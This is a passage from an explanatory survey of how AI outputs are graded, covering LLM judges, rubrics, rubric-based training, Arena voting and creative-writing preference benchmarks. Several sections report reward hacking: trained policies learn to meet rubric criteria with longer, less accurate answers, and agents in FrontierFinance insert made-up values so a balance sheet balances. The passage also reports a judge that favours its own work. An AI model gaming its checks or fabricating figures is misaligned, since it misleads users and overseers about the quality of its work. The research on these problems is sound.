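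HealthBench also tests the judge. Physicians decided whether a response met a criterion in about 61,000 examples, and the judge is scored by macro F1 on how well it matches their majority verdict. F1 for the verdict "met" is high if the judge finds most of the criteria that physicians marked as met and rarely marks others as met. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met". If physicians marked 80% of criteria as met, a judge that always answered "met" would be right 80% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

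OpenAI's own judge reached a macro F1 score of about 0.71 when the benchmark came out. This is far better than guessing, but the judge still disagreed with physicians on many verdicts, and physicians often disagree with each other. Newer models seem to do better. Mahmoud and colleagues report scores between 0.79 and 0.81 for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against human graders in medicine and science, which is about as well as human graders match each other on similar rubrics. They used different examples from OpenAI's, so comparing the two results doesn't show exactly how much judges have improved.

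A HealthBench score also seems to depend on which model judges the responses. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, Inspect Evals gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 0.51 on a sample of 250 conversations, while OpenAI had reported 0.60. On the 34 agreed behaviours, o1 had an error rate of 20%, compared with 8% in OpenAI's paper. These gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error, so the judge is a likely cause.

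Physicians who answered the HealthBench questions without AI scored 0.13. With the help of models from April 2025 they scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone. The physicians' low score without AI is more likely due to short answers than to falling that far below their own profession's standard, since 39% of the criteria test completeness and 33% test accuracy. If so, the score measures the thoroughness of a written answer more than the medical judgment behind it.

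The wider evidence from medicine is also mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges often agree moderately or strongly with experts, though agreement varies widely by task. Of the 54 studies on clinical decisions, 19 dealt with diagnosis and screening, 8 with treatment and only 5 with safety and quality of care, where a wrong grade could do the most harm.

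### Expert agreement on office work without a rubric

A rubric can only record a shared standard if experts have one. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected evidence on this across 44 occupations. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience set tasks from their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled work by models and people. They had no rubric, and a comparison took over an hour.

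The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI trained a model to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. OpenAI still recommends human graders and doesn't offer the automatic grader for every task.

An agreement rate of 71% is low for work with an accepted standard, but the experts were also judging structure, style and appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, including formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Two accountants could agree about every figure in two reports and still prefer different reports because one cares more about layout. A rubric would make their grades more consistent, but only by settling that disagreement in advance with a fixed number of points for layout.

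The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so some experts may have guessed which model had produced the work.

### Rubrics for financial models and legal advice

Finance is a more favourable test, because a spreadsheet has many parts that are clearly right or wrong. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 tasks in which a person or an AI agent builds a complete financial model of a company, for example to decide whether to buy it. People needed 18 hours on average for the ten tasks they attempted. The rubrics have up to 140 criteria, many with several levels. In one rubric, perfect sourcing earns 50 points, and one imprecise label reduces this to 20. Work that uses the wrong company filing or the wrong financial year gets zero, whatever its other merits.

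Two or three trained graders scored each AI-built spreadsheet model on the ten tasks. Their scores correlated at 0.986 with each other and 0.965 with a lead expert's. These correlations are very high, but a finance analyst guided the graders and checked their scorecards, so the scores weren't fully independent. Correlation also doesn't show whether one grader was consistently harsher than another. The remaining disagreements were mostly about whether another analyst could check and maintain the spreadsheet, and rarely about the numbers.

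An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did much worse. Its scores correlated with the human grades at 0.20 without the rubric and 0.63 with it. The rubric clearly helped, although part of the gain may come from a weak starting point, since someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions used without the rubric. Even with the rubric, the judge consistently overrated AI work. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% across all 25 tasks, while the human graders gave it 70.9% on the ten they graded. The judge also rated its own work above that of Claude Opus 4.6, and Krumdick and colleagues found signs of strong bias in its own favour.

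The LLM judge in the legal benchmark agreed more closely with the experts, perhaps because each of its verdicts was a yes or no. Chen and colleagues had three legal experts apply the rubrics to answers from six models on 50 questions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the same verdict as an expert on 79% of criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, just below the more lenient threshold of 0.60.

As with proofs, individual grading mistakes matter less when comparing models. The judge and the experts ranked 90% of pairs of models in the same order. Three other LLM judges ranked about 99% of pairs in the same order as Qwen3.6-27B. This is weaker evidence of accuracy because the 18 models they ranked included several very poor ones that are easy to rank, and because the judges may share mistakes that a lawyer would notice.

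Revising the rubrics may also have made the benchmark look more consistent. Its creators had three Qwen models of different sizes answer every question, then checked the rubric for faults when a smaller model clearly beat a larger one or when the scores barely differed. Experts reviewed each change, and the creators dropped questions that still failed to separate good answers from bad ones. This process can catch vague criteria, but it also favours questions on which larger models do better.

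Good rubrics are expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on reference answers and criteria for 872 questions, of which 649 remained. A developer who wants to train on tens of thousands of questions has a strong reason to let a model write the rubrics.

### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o or o3-mini write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, working from a reference answer. The model being trained, a small open model named Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

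They tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In one, the judge assessed each criterion separately and a program added up the weights, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, even though it gives up the main attraction of a rubric, which is that anyone can see where the points came from.

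Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, this method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31%. GPT-4o-mini judged answers both in training and on HealthBench, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. That can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where the correct answers are known.

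Another experiment separated the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. The policies trained on some of HealthBench's conversations, and the table shows their scores on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One rating, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric and the reference answer each add about 8 points on their own, and together they add 12. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving a good answer to the grader or to the model that writes the rubric. Rubrics written by physicians led to a score of 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% for model-written ones. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list of criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every question, and it did worse than rubrics written for each question.

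### Meeting the criteria without doing good work

The main objection to this method is that a policy can learn to satisfy the listed criteria without doing good work, a problem called reward hacking. Something similar happened in FrontierFinance, where the AI agents could see the rubric but were not trained on it. The rubric required the balance sheet to balance, and in several cases the agents made it balance by inserting implausible, made-up values.

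Mahmoud and colleagues studied the problem at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues had developed the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using model-written rubrics and either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many all three models rejected.

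With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end of training most of the apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, if a criterion requires a drug's side effect and what to do about it, the judge might accept a response that only names the side effect.

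A better judge can fix much of this, but it can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three leading models compared the trained policy's responses with the original model's. They chose the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

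One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead. The policy learned to write longer responses with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

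This does not establish that rubric training makes medical answers worse, because the judges of overall quality were also language models, no physician compared the responses, and each configuration ran only once. Still, the problem isn't limited to model-written rubrics. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, yet about 76% of the weight rewards content that is present, and the trained policy's HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training. Either the physicians' criteria miss the same faults, or the three models penalized long answers too heavily. Determining which is true would require physicians to read the responses without a rubric.

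### Discarding unreliable criteria

*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by researchers at Tencent and several universities, starts from the observation that an LLM judge may give the same response different scores on repeated gradings. When GPT-6 Astra graded 100 finance and law responses four times each, the total score varied for 24 of them. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, it varied for 60. If the judge's verdict on a criterion is close to random, the criterion will seem to separate good responses from bad ones when it is only adding noise.

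Their method has the judge grade each of 16 responses five times on every criterion. Suppose the criterion is that the response mentions a filing deadline. If one response passes five times out of five and another never passes, the criterion is useful. If every response passes two or three times out of five, the differences are probably chance. The reliability of the average of K verdicts is

reliability = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

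where φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. With five verdicts, a φ of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.83 and a φ of 0.1 gives 0.36. The method drops a criterion from the reward unless there is at least a 55% chance that its reliability is 0.5 or more. It keeps criteria that carry a lot of weight, and those with too little evidence either way.

More than 40% of the rubric signals were unstable when the policy trained on HealthBench. Dropping the unreliable criteria raised a small model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7%, and a larger model's from 69.7% to 74.3%. Dropping the same number of criteria at random lowered the small model's score to 43.1%, so the gain depended on which criteria were dropped. When the threshold was 70% instead of 55%, the method dropped about a quarter of the criteria, and the score fell to 44.6%, below the result with no filtering.

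The best evidence comes from a blind comparison in which experts judged overall quality without a rubric. In 100 HealthBench pairs, they preferred the new method's response 72 times and the response from ordinary rubric training 9 times. In 100 finance and law pairs, the counts were 79 and 18. The Scale study lacked this kind of human check.

The finding that the judge now agrees with experts more than 95% of the time is less convincing. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge on the finance and law tasks, agreement rose from 72% to 96%. The method dropped only 15% of the decisions, which could remove at most 15 of the original 28 points of disagreement if the other decisions stayed the same. The experts labelled the decisions separately for each method and had an extra option to drop a criterion when labelling for the new one, which may explain part of the rise.

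Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula measures reliability, not correctness, so filtering doesn't help when a judge makes the same mistake every time. In their tests, a setting that made the judge more consistent lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%. Filtering also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The experts compared two policies that had both been trained on rubrics, so their preference doesn't show that either one improved on the original model.

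Other proposals change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out random criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faulty rubrics before training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors and adding criteria that penalise specific ones, but they haven't yet tested whether this would stop a policy from padding its answers.

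## The view that quality is what most people prefer

If a chatbot's joke doesn't make the user laugh, no list of criteria can establish that it was funny. People who equate quality with popular preference think the same holds for stories, tone and page layout, because these exist to please an audience and nobody has the authority to correct the audience. An editor can't correct a reader about whether he enjoyed a story the way a doctor can correct parents about whether aspirin is safe for their baby.

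On this view, two readers can disagree about a story without either being wrong. Grading the story means asking many readers and counting their preferences.

### What a majority establishes

Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A to story B. One reader picked at random chooses A only 60% of the time, which makes a poor grade. If 101 readers vote independently, the chance that A wins is the sum of its chances of getting 51 votes, 52 votes and so on up to 101:

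P(A wins) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. The result is about 0.98. The table gives the chance that A wins for other numbers of votes and other levels of support.

| Readers who prefer A | 1 vote | 11 votes | 101 votes | 1,001 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 55% | 66% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
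| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The main statistical argument for voting is that the overall result can be stable even when single verdicts are very noisy. But with 101 votes, a story that 60% of readers prefer wins almost as surely as one that 90% prefer. The majority vote shows which taste is more common. In the 60% case, 40% of readers still prefer the other story, and collecting more votes won't change that.

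A reward model trained on every reader's vote would score the two stories about 0.4 points apart if readers split 60 to 40, and about 2.2 points apart if they split 90 to 10. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, both splits look unanimous, and the reward model learns to favour A equally strongly in either case.

The arithmetic also depends on readers voting independently. If they can see earlier votes, or if early votes move a story up the page, 101 votes may be only as informative as a far smaller number of independent ones.

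### How arenas turn votes into ratings

The best-known public vote on AI output is Arena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena (2026) reports that visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. Arena estimates one strength for each AI model, rather than one for each response, by finding the values that best predict all the votes. It reports these strengths on a scale like the Elo scale in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. An AI model that wins 60% of its battles against another is about 70 points ahead.

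Arena also publishes a range of ranks for each model, based on the margins of error. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose margins lie entirely above its own. If two models are clearly better and the margins of four others overlap with its own, it could rank anywhere from third to seventh.

In the text arena, only the person who wrote the request votes, so each pair of answers gets a single vote. Model ratings are stable because each model takes part in many battles, but one vote is weak evidence that a particular answer was good.

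Arena's automatic voting shows that a reward model can reliably identify the more popular of two models even when the public is almost evenly split. Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026, then used it to rate models released later. Arena reports a correlation above 0.98 between the reward model's ranking and the ranking from live votes. The reward model also picked the model ranked higher by live votes in every pair more than 15 points apart. On the Elo scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. Arena describes many individual votes as ambiguous, because users value different qualities and a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones.

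Developers can also distort the ratings without fooling any voter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, examined private testing followed by selective reporting of scores. Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a random error of about 5 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 8 points too high on average, and the developer can publish that one. Since September 2025, when Arena has tested a model anonymously before release, it has labelled the model's score preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

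### Adjusting for length and formatting

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked how much of a model's rating came from long, heavily formatted answers. They added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

P(left answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(left strength − right strength + γ × z)))

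z = (left length − right length) / (left length + right length)

The division expresses the length difference as a share of the two answers' combined length. An answer of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 20 gives a z of 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. The computer estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the models' strengths. It can separate length from strength because the same model writes long answers to some requests and short ones to others.

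Suppose γ is 0.6 and voters choose the left answer 60% of the time when it is twice as long as the right one. A 60% win rate requires a total gap of 0.41. Length accounts for 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20 of this, which leaves 0.21 for the model. Against answers of equal length, the model would win only about 55% of the time.

The adjustment changed the rankings considerably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. However, a longer answer may be better because it explains more, in which case the adjustment discounts real quality along with padding. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledged this and suggested randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

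The adjustment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that quality is whatever people prefer. If voters like bold headings, that is a preference like any other, and subtracting it means deciding that some of their reasons don't count. Arena conceded part of this in July 2026, writing that rewarding style isn't wrong because formatting and prose are part of communicating well. It worried instead that a polished answer can hide errors.

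Other corrections raise no such problem. In 2026 Arena found that some voters favoured whichever answer appeared on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It now corrects for both. An answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with how it is written, so removing this bias brings the count closer to what voters like. Scale AI's rival arena adjusts for length, formatting and loading time (2025). People do prefer a fast answer, but that preference is unrelated to the text.

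For factual claims, Arena has in effect stopped treating popularity as the only measure of quality. It had search agents check more than 2 million claims from real conversations, and found only a weak correlation between how popular a model was and how often its claims were true. Visitors can now choose a ranking that gives factual accuracy a default weight of 25%. The agents skip opinions and fiction, such as a claim about which of two boys a cartoon heroine should have ended up with, so Arena still judges that kind of output only by votes.

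### Reddit votes as a measure of good stories

Creative writing is a good test of this view because a story has few facts to check. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like.

They paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more votes as better. To make the labels more trustworthy, they left out stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. They also kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so that it couldn't have won by being online longer. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

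This left 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards and 43,827 training pairs from earlier years. The cleaning made a large difference. A small reward model trained on pairs chosen without regard to posting times was only about 65% accurate on the test. One trained with the time rule but without the length correction was about 70% accurate, and in most cases it strongly preferred the longer story.

The best reward models trained on the full set agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an LLM judge not trained on these pairs, reached 73%. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 70% and 71%, and the smallest judges scored below 60%. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts for each model family and kept the best, which made the comparison fair.

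A score of 78% shows that this audience's taste is partly predictable. It isn't clear how much higher a perfect grader could score. In the closest pairs, the winner had 14 votes and the loser had 10. If 24 people chose at random between two stories, the split would be at least that uneven more than half the time. People also vote for social reasons, such as encouraging a writer, and Reddit's users are more likely to be male and educated than the general public.

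For the harder test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their best reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers then compared the two. They chose the story the reward model had rated best 57% of the time and the one it had rated worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

This is a small margin for the two extremes of 64 stories. It could mean that most pairs divided readers almost evenly, in which case no single grade could do much better than the reward model's. It could also mean that readers mostly agreed with each other but the reward model was often wrong, in which case it missed a standard they share. The average alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

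### Stories without obvious mistakes

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to isolate taste. For their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, they had 20 models write responses in 51 categories, from poems and science fiction to eulogies and advertising copy. They discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

Eleven trained raters then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three raters favoured the same response, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths weren't too different. This produced 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

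Standard reward models, which return only a number, averaged 52.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the four models have identical English results in all eight genres, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out one of the duplicates raises the average to 53.5%, which is still close to chance. LLM judges averaged 53.9%.

Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, did better. The best, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese. The three generative models averaged about 65% across both languages, and one scored 50.3% in Chinese, although the paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the result for generative reward models in general.

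RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's lead may come from something in its training other than reasoning. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% as an English judge, below several judges that answer directly. In the Reddit study, training a generative reward model to reason first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Scores also varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the raters on 80.0% of English poems but 34.8% of English scripts. Some of this variation is noise. On Chinese poetry, for example, one standard reward model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%, which matches 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11. A model that guessed at random would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time.

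On the English scripts, however, 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%. There were probably only 23 pairs, but so many judges would be unlikely to err in the same direction unless they shared a preference that the raters didn't have.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Training data explains part of the gap between 78% and 52.7%. The best Reddit reward models were trained on more than 40,000 votes from the same forum. The standard reward models on WritingPreferenceBench were trained on other data, and one of them, AceMath, was built to grade mathematics, so it should not be expected to judge poetry well.

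However, training can't explain the LLM judges, which had no special training for either benchmark. Two of them took both tests.

| LLM judge | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English | WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% | 56.6% | 43.5% |

The prompts differed, but probably not by enough to explain a drop of 13 to 22 points in English. A more likely cause is that amateur stories vary more in basic competence. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that some losing stories had confusing plots, odd word choices or too many characters. A judge can notice these faults without any feeling for literature. Ying and colleagues had removed many such cues, and leading models rarely make such mistakes. The Reddit study also supports this explanation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% on stories by people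 to chance on stories by AI.

Some cues remained. The preferred English responses varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, which would be impossible if the two responses in each pair were nearly equal in length.

The labels also come from different people. A Reddit label reflects the votes of a large audience, while a WritingPreferenceBench label reflects three trained raters applying a written scale that values originality. A judge with popular taste could do well on the first and badly on the second. Three raters is also a small sample. If each rater has a 70% chance of picking the response that most such raters would prefer, the majority of three picks it only 78% of the time. Still, one model scored 81.8% on the English labels, so they contain a pattern that a model can learn, and noisy labels alone can't explain scores near 50%.

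Both benchmarks leave out close calls, which makes scores on them higher than they would be on randomly chosen pairs. If each of three raters favours one response or the other, at least two will always agree, so the rule about two of three raters can exclude a pair only when some raters score the responses equally. The required one-point gap in scores probably excludes more pairs.

### Newer judges

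Judges from 2026 do only slightly better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, a test of LLM judges on long documents that includes a sample of WritingPreferenceBench. Eight judges, including GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, averaged 57.8% on the creative writing. A version of Qwen3-32B that reasons before answering scored highest, at 63.9%, while GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 have since had successors, which may do better.

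Rubrics barely changed these scores, which averaged 57.7% without them and 57.8% with them. On one set of research reports in the same benchmark, rubrics raised the average from 55% to 71%. This supports the idea that a written standard helps with some kinds of output and not others, although a better rubric for fiction might have helped more.

Many of the judges' choices also depended on which story came first. When the researchers swapped the order, Kimi-K2.6 changed its choice on 10.6% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46.0%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62.0% and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7%. A judge that changes its choice is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on that pair.

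DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.4% overall, which means it agreed with the raters on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same story both times. Kimi-K2.6 was far more consistent, but agreed with them on only about 57% of such pairs. A developer could get better grades from DeepSeek-V4-Flash by asking twice and discarding changed verdicts, but would then have no grade for most pairs. The same method would hardly help with Kimi-K2.6, because its verdicts are already consistent and agree with the raters only slightly more often than guesses would.

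### Training by tournament

Comparisons can also replace scores in training. Asking an LLM judge which of two stories is better avoids having to define what a score of 6 means.

*ArenaRL* (2026) describes a tournament among a policy's own responses to one prompt. The reward depends on the final ranking:

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

where N is the number of responses and the best one has rank 0. With five responses, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The training program then subtracts the average and divides by the spread, so the best response gets about +1.4 and the worst about −1.4. These values are the same whether all five stories are good or all five are dreadful. That is enough to push the policy towards its better attempts, but the rewards don't show whether it is improving.

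*Tournament Style RL* describes a method that compares responses with fixed opponents instead. Before training, the developers collect and rank a small set of reference answers of varying quality. Each new response is compared with every reference, and its score is the share of comparisons it wins. A story that beats seven of ten references scores 0.7, however good the policy's other attempts are, so a score means the same thing late in training as at the start.

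Spreading the grade over several comparisons also reduces the effect of occasional mistakes by the judge. The method gave better results than existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blindly also preferred its results. But if the judge is consistently biased, for example toward ornate prose, the bias will affect every comparison and the errors won't cancel out. The references also have to be good enough, because once the policy beats all of them, every response scores 1 and the policy can't learn anything more from the comparisons.

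### Standards that writers share

Many writers and editors would reject the claim that quality is only what the audience prefers. Editors spend their careers telling authors what is wrong with their drafts, and if these judgments were only taste, two editors would seldom find the same faults.

Fein and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence for shared standards. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile reported that expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose. Rebecca Manery's 2016 study of creative-writing programmes found that different universities assign very similar reading. Manery's finding is weaker evidence, because teachers may copy each other's reading lists or assign the books they had to read as students.

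High reported agreement among experts can also overstate how much individual experts agree. Amabile's method asks people who know the field to rate work independently, without a rubric, and studies that use it usually report the reliability of the panel's average rating. By the formula for averaging repeated verdicts, ten judges whose individual ratings correlate at only 0.3 have an average with a reliability of 0.81. The panel's grades would be reproducible, but one judge's ratings would be a poor predictor of another's. Professional writers could therefore share a real standard and still be unreliable individually, much like the readers in an arena.

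In WritingPreferenceBench, a newer study, any agreement among the raters partly reflects their training. They passed a test of their ability to criticise creative writing, but they also had eight hours of joint training, in which they discussed their disagreements on 50 practice examples.

Someone who believes quality is what most people prefer can accept that writers agree with each other and reply that writers are just a smaller audience with unusual tastes. Evidence that ordinary readers agree with the professional judgment once they see the reasons for it would count against this reply. For example, an editor might tell readers who liked a story that its point of view changes halfway through. If the readers then prefer a version without the change, they had missed something by their own standards when they first judged the story. If they still prefer the original, the editor has only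 described what editors like.

The losing stories on Reddit suggest that readers and editors agree about obvious faults. One was a science-fiction story with too many characters and a rapidly shifting point of view, faults that an editor would have marked, and readers voted it down. Readers and editors may agree much less when comparing two competent stories, which is the comparison a developer needs when grading the output of a good model.

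## The view that disagreement among raters is information

When 60% of readers prefer one story and 40% prefer another, a vote produces a winner but hides that there are two audiences. Researchers who call themselves perspectivists think the split is often more useful than the winner. They apply this view well beyond fiction, including to refusals, offensive language and politics. Their case depends on the empirical claim that raters often disagree because they want different things, not because some have made a mistake.

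### From label noise to pluralism

People who build datasets have traditionally given each item one correct label and blamed disagreement on careless raters or vague instructions. In a review of six years of research on data labelling, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) call this habit the "consensus trap".

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early case against treating disagreement among raters as error. They asked people what relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. When a sentence called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence said that people had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus because antibiotics were scarce. Raters split on this one because it implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't say so. The split shows that the sentence is vague, which a majority label would hide. The spread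 of answers stabilized only at about 15 raters per sentence, while most datasets used one.

Longer instructions can raise agreement, but Aroyo and Welty warned that they do so by making raters choose answers they don't believe. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell an example from research on television violence. The researchers worked so hard for agreement that their scheme, though it produced reliable grades, put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

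Aroyo and Welty also claimed that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, which goes well beyond their evidence. Two readers who disagree can both be right about what a vague sentence implies, but not about whether antibiotics cure typhus. Kraus and Kroll's position is easier to defend. When raters count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, disagreement means someone has miscounted. But deciding whether a remark is sexist requires raters to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so their disagreement is part of the result.

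*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) applied this thinking to chatbots and described three ways a model could serve people who disagree. The table illustrates each with the question of whether eating meat is wrong.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out every reasonable position | Someone has to decide which positions are reasonable |
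| Steerable | Answers from a requested perspective, such as Buddhism | The answer may be a stereotype |
| Distributional | Says "yes" as often as a chosen population would | Harmful opinions appear as often as people hold them |

The first is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A popular falsehood could meet the second condition, and they acknowledge the risk of false balance. As one remedy, they suggest that the model state how much support each answer has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give answers of this kind.

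Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that preserving disagreement is valuable in itself (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). They compare it to a court publishing dissenting opinions alongside its one binding ruling. Their position is a moral one that no set of ratings could confirm or refute, though data can help show whether raters really want different things.

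### Why raters prefer different responses

The most detailed evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses two datasets of open-ended requests, most of them from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, and four raters said which response in each pair was better and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

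A pair of responses counted as diverging if the raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, far below the usual thresholds for acceptable agreement.

These figures alone don't show that raters want different things. If four raters share one standard but each picks the wrong response 12% of the time, they will disagree on 40% of pairs. Mistakes are a less convincing explanation when some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, which happened on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

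Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of divergence into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
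| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as robust and scalable, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In each case, both responses are sensible readings of the request, and a rater who prefers either one hasn't made a mistake.

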